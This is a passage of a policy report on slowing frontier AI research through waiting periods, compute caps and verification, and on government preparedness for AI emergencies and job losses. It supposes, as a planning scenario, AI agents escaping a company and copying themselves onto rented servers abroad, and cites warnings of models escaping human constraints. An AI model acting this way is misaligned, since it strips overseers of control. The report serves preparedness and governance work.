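The last mechanism moves resources away from the riskiest research. In IFP's version of pacing, crossing a threshold would give companies incentives to shift staff and compute to safety, society's defences or new applications of existing AI. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies this yet. It wants CAISI to prepare guidelines first, including a plan to keep the companies commercially viable. IFP also expects that even paced development could be much faster than today's, which would disappoint many people who want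 a slowdown.

### What would a 75-day wait achieve?

Take a wait of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range of 60 to 90, and suppose that a company produces a new frontier model every four months, each of which helps to build the next. If all progress stopped during the wait, a cycle would take 6.5 months instead of four, and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would grow in proportion:

3.6 × 6.5 / 4 ≈ 5.9 months

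Task length would then grow about fourfold in a year instead of tenfold. A danger four doublings away would arrive in 23 months instead of 14, nearly the 24 months a government needed to build a testing body in the earlier example.

This is the largest effect the wait could have. It assumes that every company obeys, each model brings the same improvement, and nobody can do anything useful towards the next model until the wait ends. But researchers would keep working, with help from the previous model. Training runs can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, and could continue through the wait. New chips would keep arriving.

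The AI Futures Project estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. More realistically, then, a company that gave up all of that help during the wait would still work at about 60% of its normal speed.

| Wait | Doubling time if all progress stops | Doubling time at 60% speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 4.0 months | 3.8 months |
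| 60 days | 5.4 months | 4.3 months |
| 75 days | 5.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 90 days | 6.3 months | 4.7 months |

Even the last column probably overstates the effect, because the company would lose only its newest model, not all its AI help. Anthropic's 14-day wait barely changes the trend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) sees the gap between 14 days and Amodei's proposal as a sign of the commercial pressure on the company. Amodei replies that a short wait at least stops a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

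A waiting period would matter more if AI did nearly all the research, because human work would no longer offset the slowdown and new model generations might otherwise arrive within weeks of each other. Lifland and colleagues therefore want a compute cap to slow progress now and a waiting period to slow it after research is fully automated.

### What counts as self-improvement?

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement would have a clear meaning. Lorica, who writes about data and AI and is generally wary of new regulation, distinguishes an AI system that makes one limited improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. A coding agent that speeds up a training program could fit either description. Engineers at every leading company already use such agents, so a broad definition would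 outlaw ordinary work, while a narrow one might not prohibit anything.

SB 27 avoids part of this problem by restricting what a company does with a new model, whatever the model is called. The company could not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to "materially improve" training methods. But if an engineer asks the model to repair a slow data-loading script, and training then runs 3% faster, it's hard to say whether that is a material improvement. Lifland and colleagues like the definition but think it may be too vague to enforce.

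They worry more about models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which the bill exempts. Because training methods improve quickly, a new model just below the limit may already be better at research than the older, larger models a company could use during the wait. A company could do its research with small models and ignore the rule. A startup could also use a large developer's newest model for research without a wait and sell the results back. Removing the exemption would solve the first problem. The second is harder to solve because a rule that covered every customer who works on AI would affect thousands of companies and universities.

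Lorica objects to proposals that would require three to nine months of public use before a company may use a model for its own research. Public use reveals little about how a model behaves when it has access to a laboratory's training systems. A shorter wait would be more useful if it were spent testing the model with that access.

### Checking compliance inside a company

SB 27 would make the largest developers publish reports on their models' abilities, how they divide up their compute, and how much employees think AI speeds up their work. Independent verification of those reports would not begin until October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit.

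Developers could also choose their own method of counting operations. A company with several kinds of chip could run its research on the chips where its method counts the fewest operations, and report a lower research share without changing anything important. Embedded evaluators would help because they could see which jobs run on which computers, which would make them difficult to mislead this way.

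The penalties are at least more serious than those in SB 53. Each day of a violation could cost $1 million or a still-unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Only the attorney general could bring a case, which might take months to prepare. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers would let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. From July 2027, SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services restrict the rate of AI progress in other ways, and legislators should define that power more tightly.

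The timetable is also very ambitious. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January, less than three months before the cap and the wait are supposed to start. A law taking effect that soon would normally need a two-thirds vote. Congress could also intervene. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* notes that Obernolte and Trahan's draft override of state laws, not yet formally introduced, could conflict with some of California's proposals.

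Lifland and colleagues fear that even April may be too late, since one of them gives May 2027 as the median date for a superhuman AI researcher. Most forecasters expect it later. If a forecast such as METR's 2032 is right, spending a year closing the loopholes would do little harm, and better verification might help the bill more than an early start.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A joint promise to release better models more slowly looks like such an agreement, whatever its motive. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal by publicly supporting a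 slowdown.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because a company allowed to discuss release dates with its rivals for safety reasons could also use those discussions to reduce competition.

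A law would avoid most of the antitrust risk. If Congress or California imposes the same wait on everyone, the companies don't need to make an agreement with each other, and American courts generally protect companies that lobby for a law together. Each company can also legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has. The risk is greatest for a voluntary pact among the leading companies, which is unfortunately also the fastest way to start slowing development. Regulators could reduce the risk by saying which subjects companies can safely discuss, such as security flaws and test methods, and which they can't, such as prices and launch dates.

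### What would people lose?

Faster AI development could bring new medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth, and any slowdown delays some of them. In the most extreme version of the 75-day example, models that would have taken twelve months to arrive take about nineteen and a half. If one of them would have found a treatment for a fatal disease, people would die during the delay. IFP takes this harm seriously, which is one reason it wants thresholds based on careful analysis.

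How much users would lose in a slowdown depends heavily on how it is done. Under SB 27's wait, customers could still buy a new model on the day it came out, because only its use in AI research would have to stop. A compute cap might even make AI cheaper for a while, because companies would have spare chips to sell. Users would lose far more under the draft international agreement, which would allow existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but no better general-purpose models for as long as the halt lasted.

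### Would a slower America lose its lead?

Estimates of the American lead over China are fairly similar. IFP puts it at about eight months, and Parekh reports Amodei's view that it is rarely more than six to twelve months. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Pacing would erode America's lead much more slowly than a pause. Suppose China is eight months behind and continues to double task length every 3.6 months. If America stopped completely, China would catch up in eight months. If the 75-day wait had its maximum effect, China would need about 21 months. If the wait instead lengthened America's doubling time to a more realistic 4.5 months, China would need 40. The argument that any slowdown hands victory to China is therefore too simple. However, America would still be losing its lead, and the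 calculation assumes that Chinese companies don't speed up.

### What has China said?

Chinese official language has become more mixed since the foreign ministry dismissed September's call as fearmongering, a response that might have suggested China would never cooperate. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). In the same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), called this the strongest language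 on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay isn't binding, and China's domestic safety standards don't limit how fast it develops AI. Chinese leaders who fear losing control of AI still have their own reason to slow down, whether or not they trust America's motives. But they may also suspect that a limit agreed now would keep China in second place.

The American and Chinese governments already talk about AI. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei has applauded. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick call might prevent Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. A hotline is cheap and useful even if the two countries never agree on anything else, though it doesn't restrict development. IFP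 wants the two governments to use their dialogue to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare for verification.

### What can inspectors see?

Neither country would accept the other's word for a slowdown. Frontier training does leave something to inspect, because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few factories can make them. IFP describes four ways to check how a data centre uses its chips:

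- Meters record signals such as power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work is running.
- Secure mechanisms in the chips confirm particular facts about their use.
- Automatic spot checks repeat a small sample of the work and compare the results.
- A trusted AI inspector examines secret data, reports only whether there was a breach, and then erases its memory.

None of these is ready for use between governments that expect each other to cheat. IFP says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on the technology. It proposes a consortium of government and industry, a pilot data centre, and a contest in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them undetected. Test equipment might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is little compared with what AI companies spend on training. Project Vela, which the Pentagon's research agency ran to check Soviet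 compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban, is a good precedent. IFP warns that without better technology, governments that wanted an agreement would have to carry out large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

Even perfect equipment at declared data centres would not reveal undeclared ones, so intelligence agencies would have to look for those with satellites, infrared sensors, chip sales records and informants. Scher and colleagues want to locate existing chips as well as new ones, because the total number outside the system is what matters. They would check compliance with the research ban partly by interviewing scientists with the necessary skills, who number perhaps a few thousand to tens of thousands. Interviews would not reliably reveal a better training method that a scientist wanted to hide.

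Pacing is in one way harder to verify than a ban. A meter may be able to detect that a data centre is training a large model, but it would have much more trouble distinguishing an AI agent that is repairing a customer's software from one that is designing the next model, because both involve running a finished model on programming tasks. A waiting period depends on that distinction. Inside the United States, an embedded evaluator could look at the agent's instructions, but neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other's evaluators into its laboratories. An international deal would therefore be easier to check if it began with limits on very large training runs. Scher and colleagues add that once models can automate AI research, governments will have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them, which takes more intrusive inspection. This is a strong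 reason to develop verification technology early.

### Chips and distillation

Export controls are meant to preserve the American lead by keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Amodei wants to keep strong controls, stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres, and protect model weights and trade secrets from theft. IFP would tighten the controls on chip-making equipment, close gaps in the controls on chips, and track where American chips are sold. Tracking sales would also help verify compliance with a treaty, since verifiers would need to know where the chips are.

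Developers short of chips can use distillation, which means sending many questions to a stronger model and training their own on the answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

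The American and Chinese governments disagree about how serious distillation is. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique during talks in July. One American official said Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second account seems somewhat more credible, because those two people are closer to the work and the American official has a policy to defend.

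If Washington is right that Chinese companies depend on copying American models through distillation, slowing American development is less risky than its opponents think, because those companies will slow down too. If distillation matters little, stopping it will not protect America's lead. It is inconsistent to argue both that China depends on American models and that it would race ahead as soon as America slowed down.

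### Does a lead buy time or feed a race?

Amodei and IFP both treat a lead as time that the United States can use. A country that is a year ahead can delay a dangerous model for three months, fix the problem and still be first. It is also in a stronger position to negotiate, since its rival has more to gain from an agreement. On this view, export controls and pacing work together because the controls lengthen the lead and pacing uses some of it for safety.

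The opposing argument is that a lead frightens the country behind. Chan and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or take action before that happened. To Beijing, the United States appears to be trying to win when it restricts China's access to chips while building the strongest models, and its talk of safety may sound like a trick. That gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and speed up its AI development. Scher and colleagues accept this argument and would give up the American lead in exchange for a halt that both countries can verify.

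Amodei thinks a leading company has more power to improve its rivals' safety practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. The same is probably true of countries.

The first argument depends on the leader using its extra time for safety work. Anthropic's six-week delay equals about a sixth of an eight-month national lead, but if other American companies keep training during it, the country as a whole has not slowed. A binding rule for every American developer would slow the whole country and give American negotiators a real concession to offer. They could also offer to relax some chip controls in return for inspections, though Amodei and IFP want to keep the controls strong. China has little reason to accept limits that leave it permanently behind, so Washington may eventually have to choose between keeping all of its lead and getting an agreement.

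## How can governments prepare for an AI emergency?

Governments need to be able to withstand the attacks and accidents they fail to prevent. Even if the United States and China agreed to slow frontier development, people could keep using existing models, some of which can already help attackers. Restrictions on American models also work only temporarily. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to run a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. Tests also miss weaknesses, as the early bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards showed.

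IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defence double about every five months and that open models are about eight months behind the best closed ones. If so, the closed models are about three times as capable, which gives defenders who get them first an advantage until open models catch up.

### Planning without a forecast

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and harm, then prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans didn't allow for a virus that people could spread before they felt ill, as happened with COVID-19.

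*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that defence planners have used for decades. Planners identify what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without deciding which is most likely.

1. Write varied scenarios. For cyberattacks, planners might vary whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI system, and whether a human approves each action. Three yes-or-no features give eight scenarios. Without such a rule, planners tend to write about whatever worries them at the time. Of the 15 scenarios behind the main American list of emergency capabilities, 12 concerned terrorism.
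2. List the abilities that each scenario demands. Each is an action and a target, such as "contain" and "computing power".
3. Rate every ability in every scenario. Would it help, and how much? Could a competent government improvise it in time? Could anything else replace it? How much harm would it do to bystanders?
4. Choose. Keep the abilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm. Add those that nothing else can replace in the worst scenarios, if they are cheap enough.
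5. Give each ability an owner, with the money and legal authority to use it.
6. Rehearse. Chatham House, a think tank in London, recommends table-top exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis and discover what they can't do.
7. Revise the plan when agreed signs appear, such as a free model that can carry out a complete cyberattack.

This section considers three scenarios. In the first, automated attacks hit hundreds of hospitals and water companies in one weekend. In the second, someone releases a virus designed with AI. In the third, AI agents escape from a company and copy themselves onto rented servers in several countries. The ratings below are rough and only illustrate the method.

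| Ability | Cyberattacks | Engineered virus | Escaped agents | Possible US owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One official in charge, with tested contacts | Essential | Essential | Essential | White House |
| Fast software repair | Essential | Little use | Useful | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| Power to suspend a model or cut off rented servers | Useful | Little use | Essential | Commerce Department |
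| Detection of unknown viruses | Little use | Essential | Little use | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| Stocks of respirators | Little use | Essential | Little use | Health department |

Putting an official in charge is the first priority, because it helps in all three scenarios and costs very little. Virus detection and respirators help in only one scenario, but it could be the deadliest, and nothing else would replace them. A rehearsal would quickly reveal a gap in the power to cut off servers, because an American order may not reach a server in another country. Whoever holds that power therefore needs contacts in other countries before the agents escape.

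Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of their 65 abilities and judged that a government would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for choosing among the abilities. Such coordination helps in almost every scenario but rarely ends a crisis by itself. Mobilising institutions could stop a crisis outright in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing models already in use. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 abilities had no substitute, so a single gap could defeat the whole response.

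The results are weak evidence, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Their own team assigned the ratings, with at most two per ability, and "coordination" is so broad that it would probably score well in any crisis. A full exercise would cover 65 abilities in 28 scenarios, so an expert who rated every combination would make 1,820 judgments. The method also shows only what a government should be able to do, not what a particular government can do now or when to spend the money.

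### China's four phases

China already has a general emergency response system that can cover AI emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's Emergency Response Law divides every emergency into four phases. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and set out ten types of incident and four levels of severity.

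Zhang and colleagues want to add danger thresholds of the kind that Western companies use in their safety frameworks:

- **Prevention and preparedness:** the developer names dangerous abilities in advance and commits to safeguards for each.
- **Monitoring and early warning:** the developer tests its models for those abilities regularly, and companies that rent out computing power watch for agents copying themselves.
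- **Response and rescue:** the developer restricts or suspends the model and reports to the authorities.
- **Recovery and reconstruction:** investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and everyone rehearses the incident later.

For example, a developer might commit to blocking detailed virology answers once its model can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work. If a test then showed that ability, the developer would immediately know what to do. China could enforce such commitments through its existing register, because companies must already submit documents and pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. Regulators would require the documents to include the thresholds and the assessment to include tests for catastrophic risks.

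The existing assessment mostly covers the content of a model's answers, discrimination and individual rights. A survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any results from risk evaluations. Western companies aren't reliable either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which Zhang and colleagues reasonably see as a reason to put thresholds into law. But thresholds only help with dangers that someone has thought to test for, and they help little in the last two phases.

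China has shown that it can restrict an AI agent quickly. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, regulators soon restricted it in state-owned firms and government agencies. This was fairly easy because the state could give orders to its own organisations, but stopping agents that spread by themselves would be much harder.

### What do the US, Britain and the EU have?

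**Legal powers.** The EU has the clearest legal basis for restricting a dangerous model, because the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall it. The EU's code of practice also helps with planning, since developers that follow it must define at least one level of risk above anything current models have reached and estimate when their models will pass it. They must also report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and serious cybersecurity breaches within five. American powers are less well suited to restricting a dangerous model, as the Fable 5 case showed. The state laws mainly produce reports, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that a report is only useful to someone who can trace the problem, contain it and repair the damage.

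Governments can name someone to lead preparation for AI emergencies. Britain's Cabinet Office reviewed all 23 of the country's emergency-response capabilities in 2026, for the first time with a team that challenged the findings. That is a good process, but nobody has the job of working out what AI emergencies would require across departments. The national risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure, and the assessment behind it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. In the US, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs an "SI Force" for AI. In August, IFP still wanted the White House to define which agency does what.

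**Exercises.** Britain's review is a natural place to rehearse AI scenarios. Such work needs to be kept up to date. The American list of emergency capabilities, for example, still reflects scenarios from the mid-2000s.

**Contacts abroad.** Chatham House wants the international network of AI safety institutes to set up rapid-response teams, starting among allies that already share intelligence. The teams would build on the kind of direct contact between technical experts that worked outside normal diplomacy during the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements before anyone is ready to sign them. American officials had a full draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft on escaped AI agents could specify who calls whom and which servers each country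 would shut down.

### Defences against cyberattacks

Software makers can repair only the flaws they know about, so early access to strong models is one of the most useful things an AI company can give defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are the main examples. IFP proposes a larger, three-year national version called Operation Patchlight, which would give AI security tools and free computing power to the people who protect critical infrastructure, so they can find and repair flaws in open-source software. Open-source software is a sensible target because one repair can protect the thousands of organisations that may rely on the same component.

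Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody installs the fixes. A small hospital may have one technician and machines it can't switch off during the day. Public money for staff and replacement equipment would probably help it more than another AI tool. Governments should also track how long they take to install released fixes on their own systems, since the number of flaws found is a poor measure of safety.

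A more ambitious proposal, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of important open-source code by 2030 in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common errors in how programs use memory. The rewrite would remove whole classes of flaws, but mistakes in the translation could break software that works today, so people would have to test the new code thoroughly.

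IFP gives no costs or results for these cyber programmes. But it argues persuasively that they could help avoid restrictions on AI models, since the government might not have restricted the release of Mythos if defenders had been able to repair flaws quickly.

### Defences against engineered viruses

Whether AI gives beginners much help with biological weapons is still disputed. IFP says the measured effect was not significant in mid-2025, though models have improved on every biology test since. But biological defences are slow to build, so governments need to start early.

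The first defence against a biological attack is to stop attackers buying the DNA they would need. Companies make DNA to order, and they can screen orders by checking both the customer and the sequence before shipping. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation amendment, now before Congress, would require American suppliers to do this. When screening is voluntary, an attacker can go to a supplier that doesn't check. A national law wouldn't cover foreign suppliers, so it would work better if other countries passed similar laws.

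The second is to notice an outbreak early. Ordinary tests look for known viruses, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect unfamiliar ones. IFP wants the CDC to add it to existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients, at a cost of $80 million a year. If a pandemic would cost the United States $1 trillion, the system would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of one by 1 in 12,500, or by reducing the damage by an equivalent amount. It would also help against natural outbreaks, so it would be useful even if no AI emergency occurred.

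Detection saves few lives unless people can then protect themselves. IFP recommends stockpiles of respirators, factories kept ready to make vaccines and drugs, and advance orders for antivirals that work against many viruses. It also recommends large trials of methods for cleaning indoor air, such as far-ultraviolet light. Respirators are the best place to start, because they work before anyone has identified the virus.

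### The cryptography disclosures

In late 2026, companies and governments had to handle a dangerous discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in encryption used across the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government and kept the methods secret. The *New York Times* later reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026) adds in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request came weeks before the public warnings.

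- **30 November:** Anthropic publishes separate research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers find no threat to cryptography in use.
- **2 December:** The NSA tells operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new "post-quantum" standards, and mentions the companies' private discoveries. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say there is no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies back the move.
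- **3 December:** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, says it remains confident in the post-quantum ones and promises a faster timetable for retiring older ones.
- **5 December:** Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirm their discoveries and say that the post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses.

The companies did well to report the weaknesses promptly, restrict access to them and tighten security around their strongest models. Defenders could also switch to post-quantum standards, which already existed, and President Trump had ordered a faster move to them in June. Years of preparation for quantum computers thus helped against a different threat, a good example of an ability that works in several scenarios.

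Communication went badly because officials didn't say which algorithms were affected, so the public had to guess from hints. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of them. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both main types of current web encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the change a strategic priority and said people were reading too much into the warnings. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard that a widely used method called P-256 was "broken", a word cryptographers use even for weaknesses that may be far from practical to exploit. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an American official eventually told people they didn't have to hoard food.

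Some secrecy was justified, because naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators to remove particular methods, including some that websites commonly use. Attackers could infer from this where to look, so officials lost some of the benefit of secrecy and still left the public confused. On the first day, one agency should have published a plain statement of which systems to replace first and how soon, without describing the attack. Soghoian's understanding is that the independent experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy, which made it harder for anyone outside government to correct the rumours.

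Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than before. Most organisations have less money and expertise, and the NSA warns that some devices have cryptography built into the hardware and may need replacing. Soghoian fears a rushed repeat of the Y2K preparations, without the years of planning and testing, and notes that hurried changes can themselves take important systems offline. For the longer term, Otto (2026) recommends in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that organisations buy systems in which they can easily swap one algorithm for another.

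The reported request for a pause is harder to judge. Limiting research to a small team makes a leak less likely while everyone upgrades. But researchers in other countries will keep looking, and defenders need to know which systems are weak. The companies give both of these reasons for continuing in their statement, and they don't announce a pause. Restricting who can see an attack seems easier to justify than stopping the search for one.

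The NSA is also an awkward choice to oversee this work, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret for spying. There is no public evidence that it did, but nobody without access to classified information can answer the question. Officials from outside the intelligence agencies should take part in any decision to keep such weaknesses secret, because the whole economy depends on the same cryptography.

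### When emergency powers outlast the emergency

The NSA's request had no published criteria, time limit or appeal. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compares the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The request may well have been wise, but the public cannot check, and companies that depend on the government's goodwill may find it hard to refuse.

Emergency powers can also be dangerous themselves. Mengesha and colleagues list the concentration of power as one of four classes of crisis, alongside loss of control, biological threats and cyberattacks. A power to switch off AI systems would help against escaped agents, but a president could also use it against a company that refused to help with surveillance. Chan and colleagues add that automating government work could eventually let someone seize power with fewer people's cooperation. Officials who refuse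 unlawful orders would then be less of a safeguard.

Governments can reduce the risk that emergency powers are misused by starting with defences that give them no power over anyone. Respirators, software repairs and wastewater tests cost money, but nobody can use them to punish an opponent. DNA screening puts a small burden on suppliers and customers. Only a few scenarios, mainly those with escaped AI agents, need a power to shut things down.

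Chatham House recommends that emergency powers have triggers defined in advance, limits set by courts and strict transparency. The powers should also expire. An order to suspend a model or block a release could have a short time limit that only a court can extend, and a wider state of emergency might lapse after 60 days unless the legislature voted to renew it. Anyone who wanted to keep the powers would then have to justify them again, in public where possible. Once the danger has passed, officials should publish what they did, even if some technical details stay secret.

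Chatham House wants emergency powers to start automatically when a trigger is met. This prevents officials from inventing an emergency or ignoring a real one, but a badly chosen trigger could activate the powers needlessly or fail to activate them when they are needed. California, for instance, considered the attack on Hugging Face to be outside its definition of a critical incident. It would be safer for the trigger to start only the milder measures automatically, such as calling in experts, alerting other countries and requiring the company to hand over its logs. A named official should have to decide whether to shut down a service and sign the order.

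## How can governments prepare for lost jobs and for using AI themselves?

Unlike a cyberattack, job losses from AI would probably build up over years, and governments might not notice when they start. By December 2026 researchers had not found mass unemployment caused by AI, but there is fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to start careers in the occupations AI affects most. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

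### Who has lost work so far?

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month using records from the payroll firm ADP. It ranks occupations by exposure, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

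Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these companies rose by about 6%. Young workers are falling behind mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they mostly use it as an assistant.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so higher rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

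Studies using other data find similar results. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures the exposure of each college major by the jobs its graduates usually take. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most exposed new graduates, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) finds that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but finds no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The ifo Institute in Munich reports a similar pattern in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026).

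The best evidence on the other side comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out an average effect of more than 2% on chatbot users' earnings or hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but companies that had adopted chatbots were not driving the decline, which makes it hard to attribute the whole American gap to AI.

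However, the Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents were far weaker than they are now. The comparison could also miss an effect on both groups of companies, for instance if some that hadn't adopted AI stopped hiring because they expected to adopt it.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses more recent data and finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates. This conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems to, because a graduate who wanted to work in a bank but ends up working in a bar counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at graduates as a whole, including those in occupations that AI barely affects.

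The junior share of staff can fall without a drop in the number of junior jobs. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 154 million employment records from 41 countries. It finds that the junior share fell at foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI, mainly because the affiliates employed more people in senior roles.

### Why national statistics may react late

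Suppose a company has 1,000 accountants, of whom 100 leave every year. If it replaces only half of those who leave, it will have 900 after two years without laying anyone off, and nobody will have claimed unemployment benefits. The 100 people it would otherwise have hired will be working for other employers, taking postgraduate courses or living with their parents.

Something like this may be happening nationally. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to the report, the shortfall comes from people failing to get jobs rather than losing them. The 1.5 million is a poor estimate of AI's effect, since interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic also moved employment away from its old trend. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*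 (Kaymak, 2026) confirms that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI because people take longer to find a new job, while they leave their old ones no faster than before.

The official unemployment rate generally leaves out people who haven't looked for work in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching, the rate for recent graduates rose by nearly two percentage points. Gould reports in *A weakening labor market* that American payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment edged down to 4.0% because people left the labour force. One month of data can't show how AI is affecting jobs, but a falling unemployment rate doesn't prove that people are finding work.

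The affected group is also small. If young workers in exposed occupations made up 4% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall would reduce total employment by less than 0.8%, even if none of those affected found other work. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy could hide a drop that small for years.

Employers may also change the work before they change the number of workers. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones such as checking what the AI had written. This may continue indefinitely, or only until employers learn to manage with fewer people. We can't yet tell which from pay and employment figures.

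### The economists' statement of July 2026

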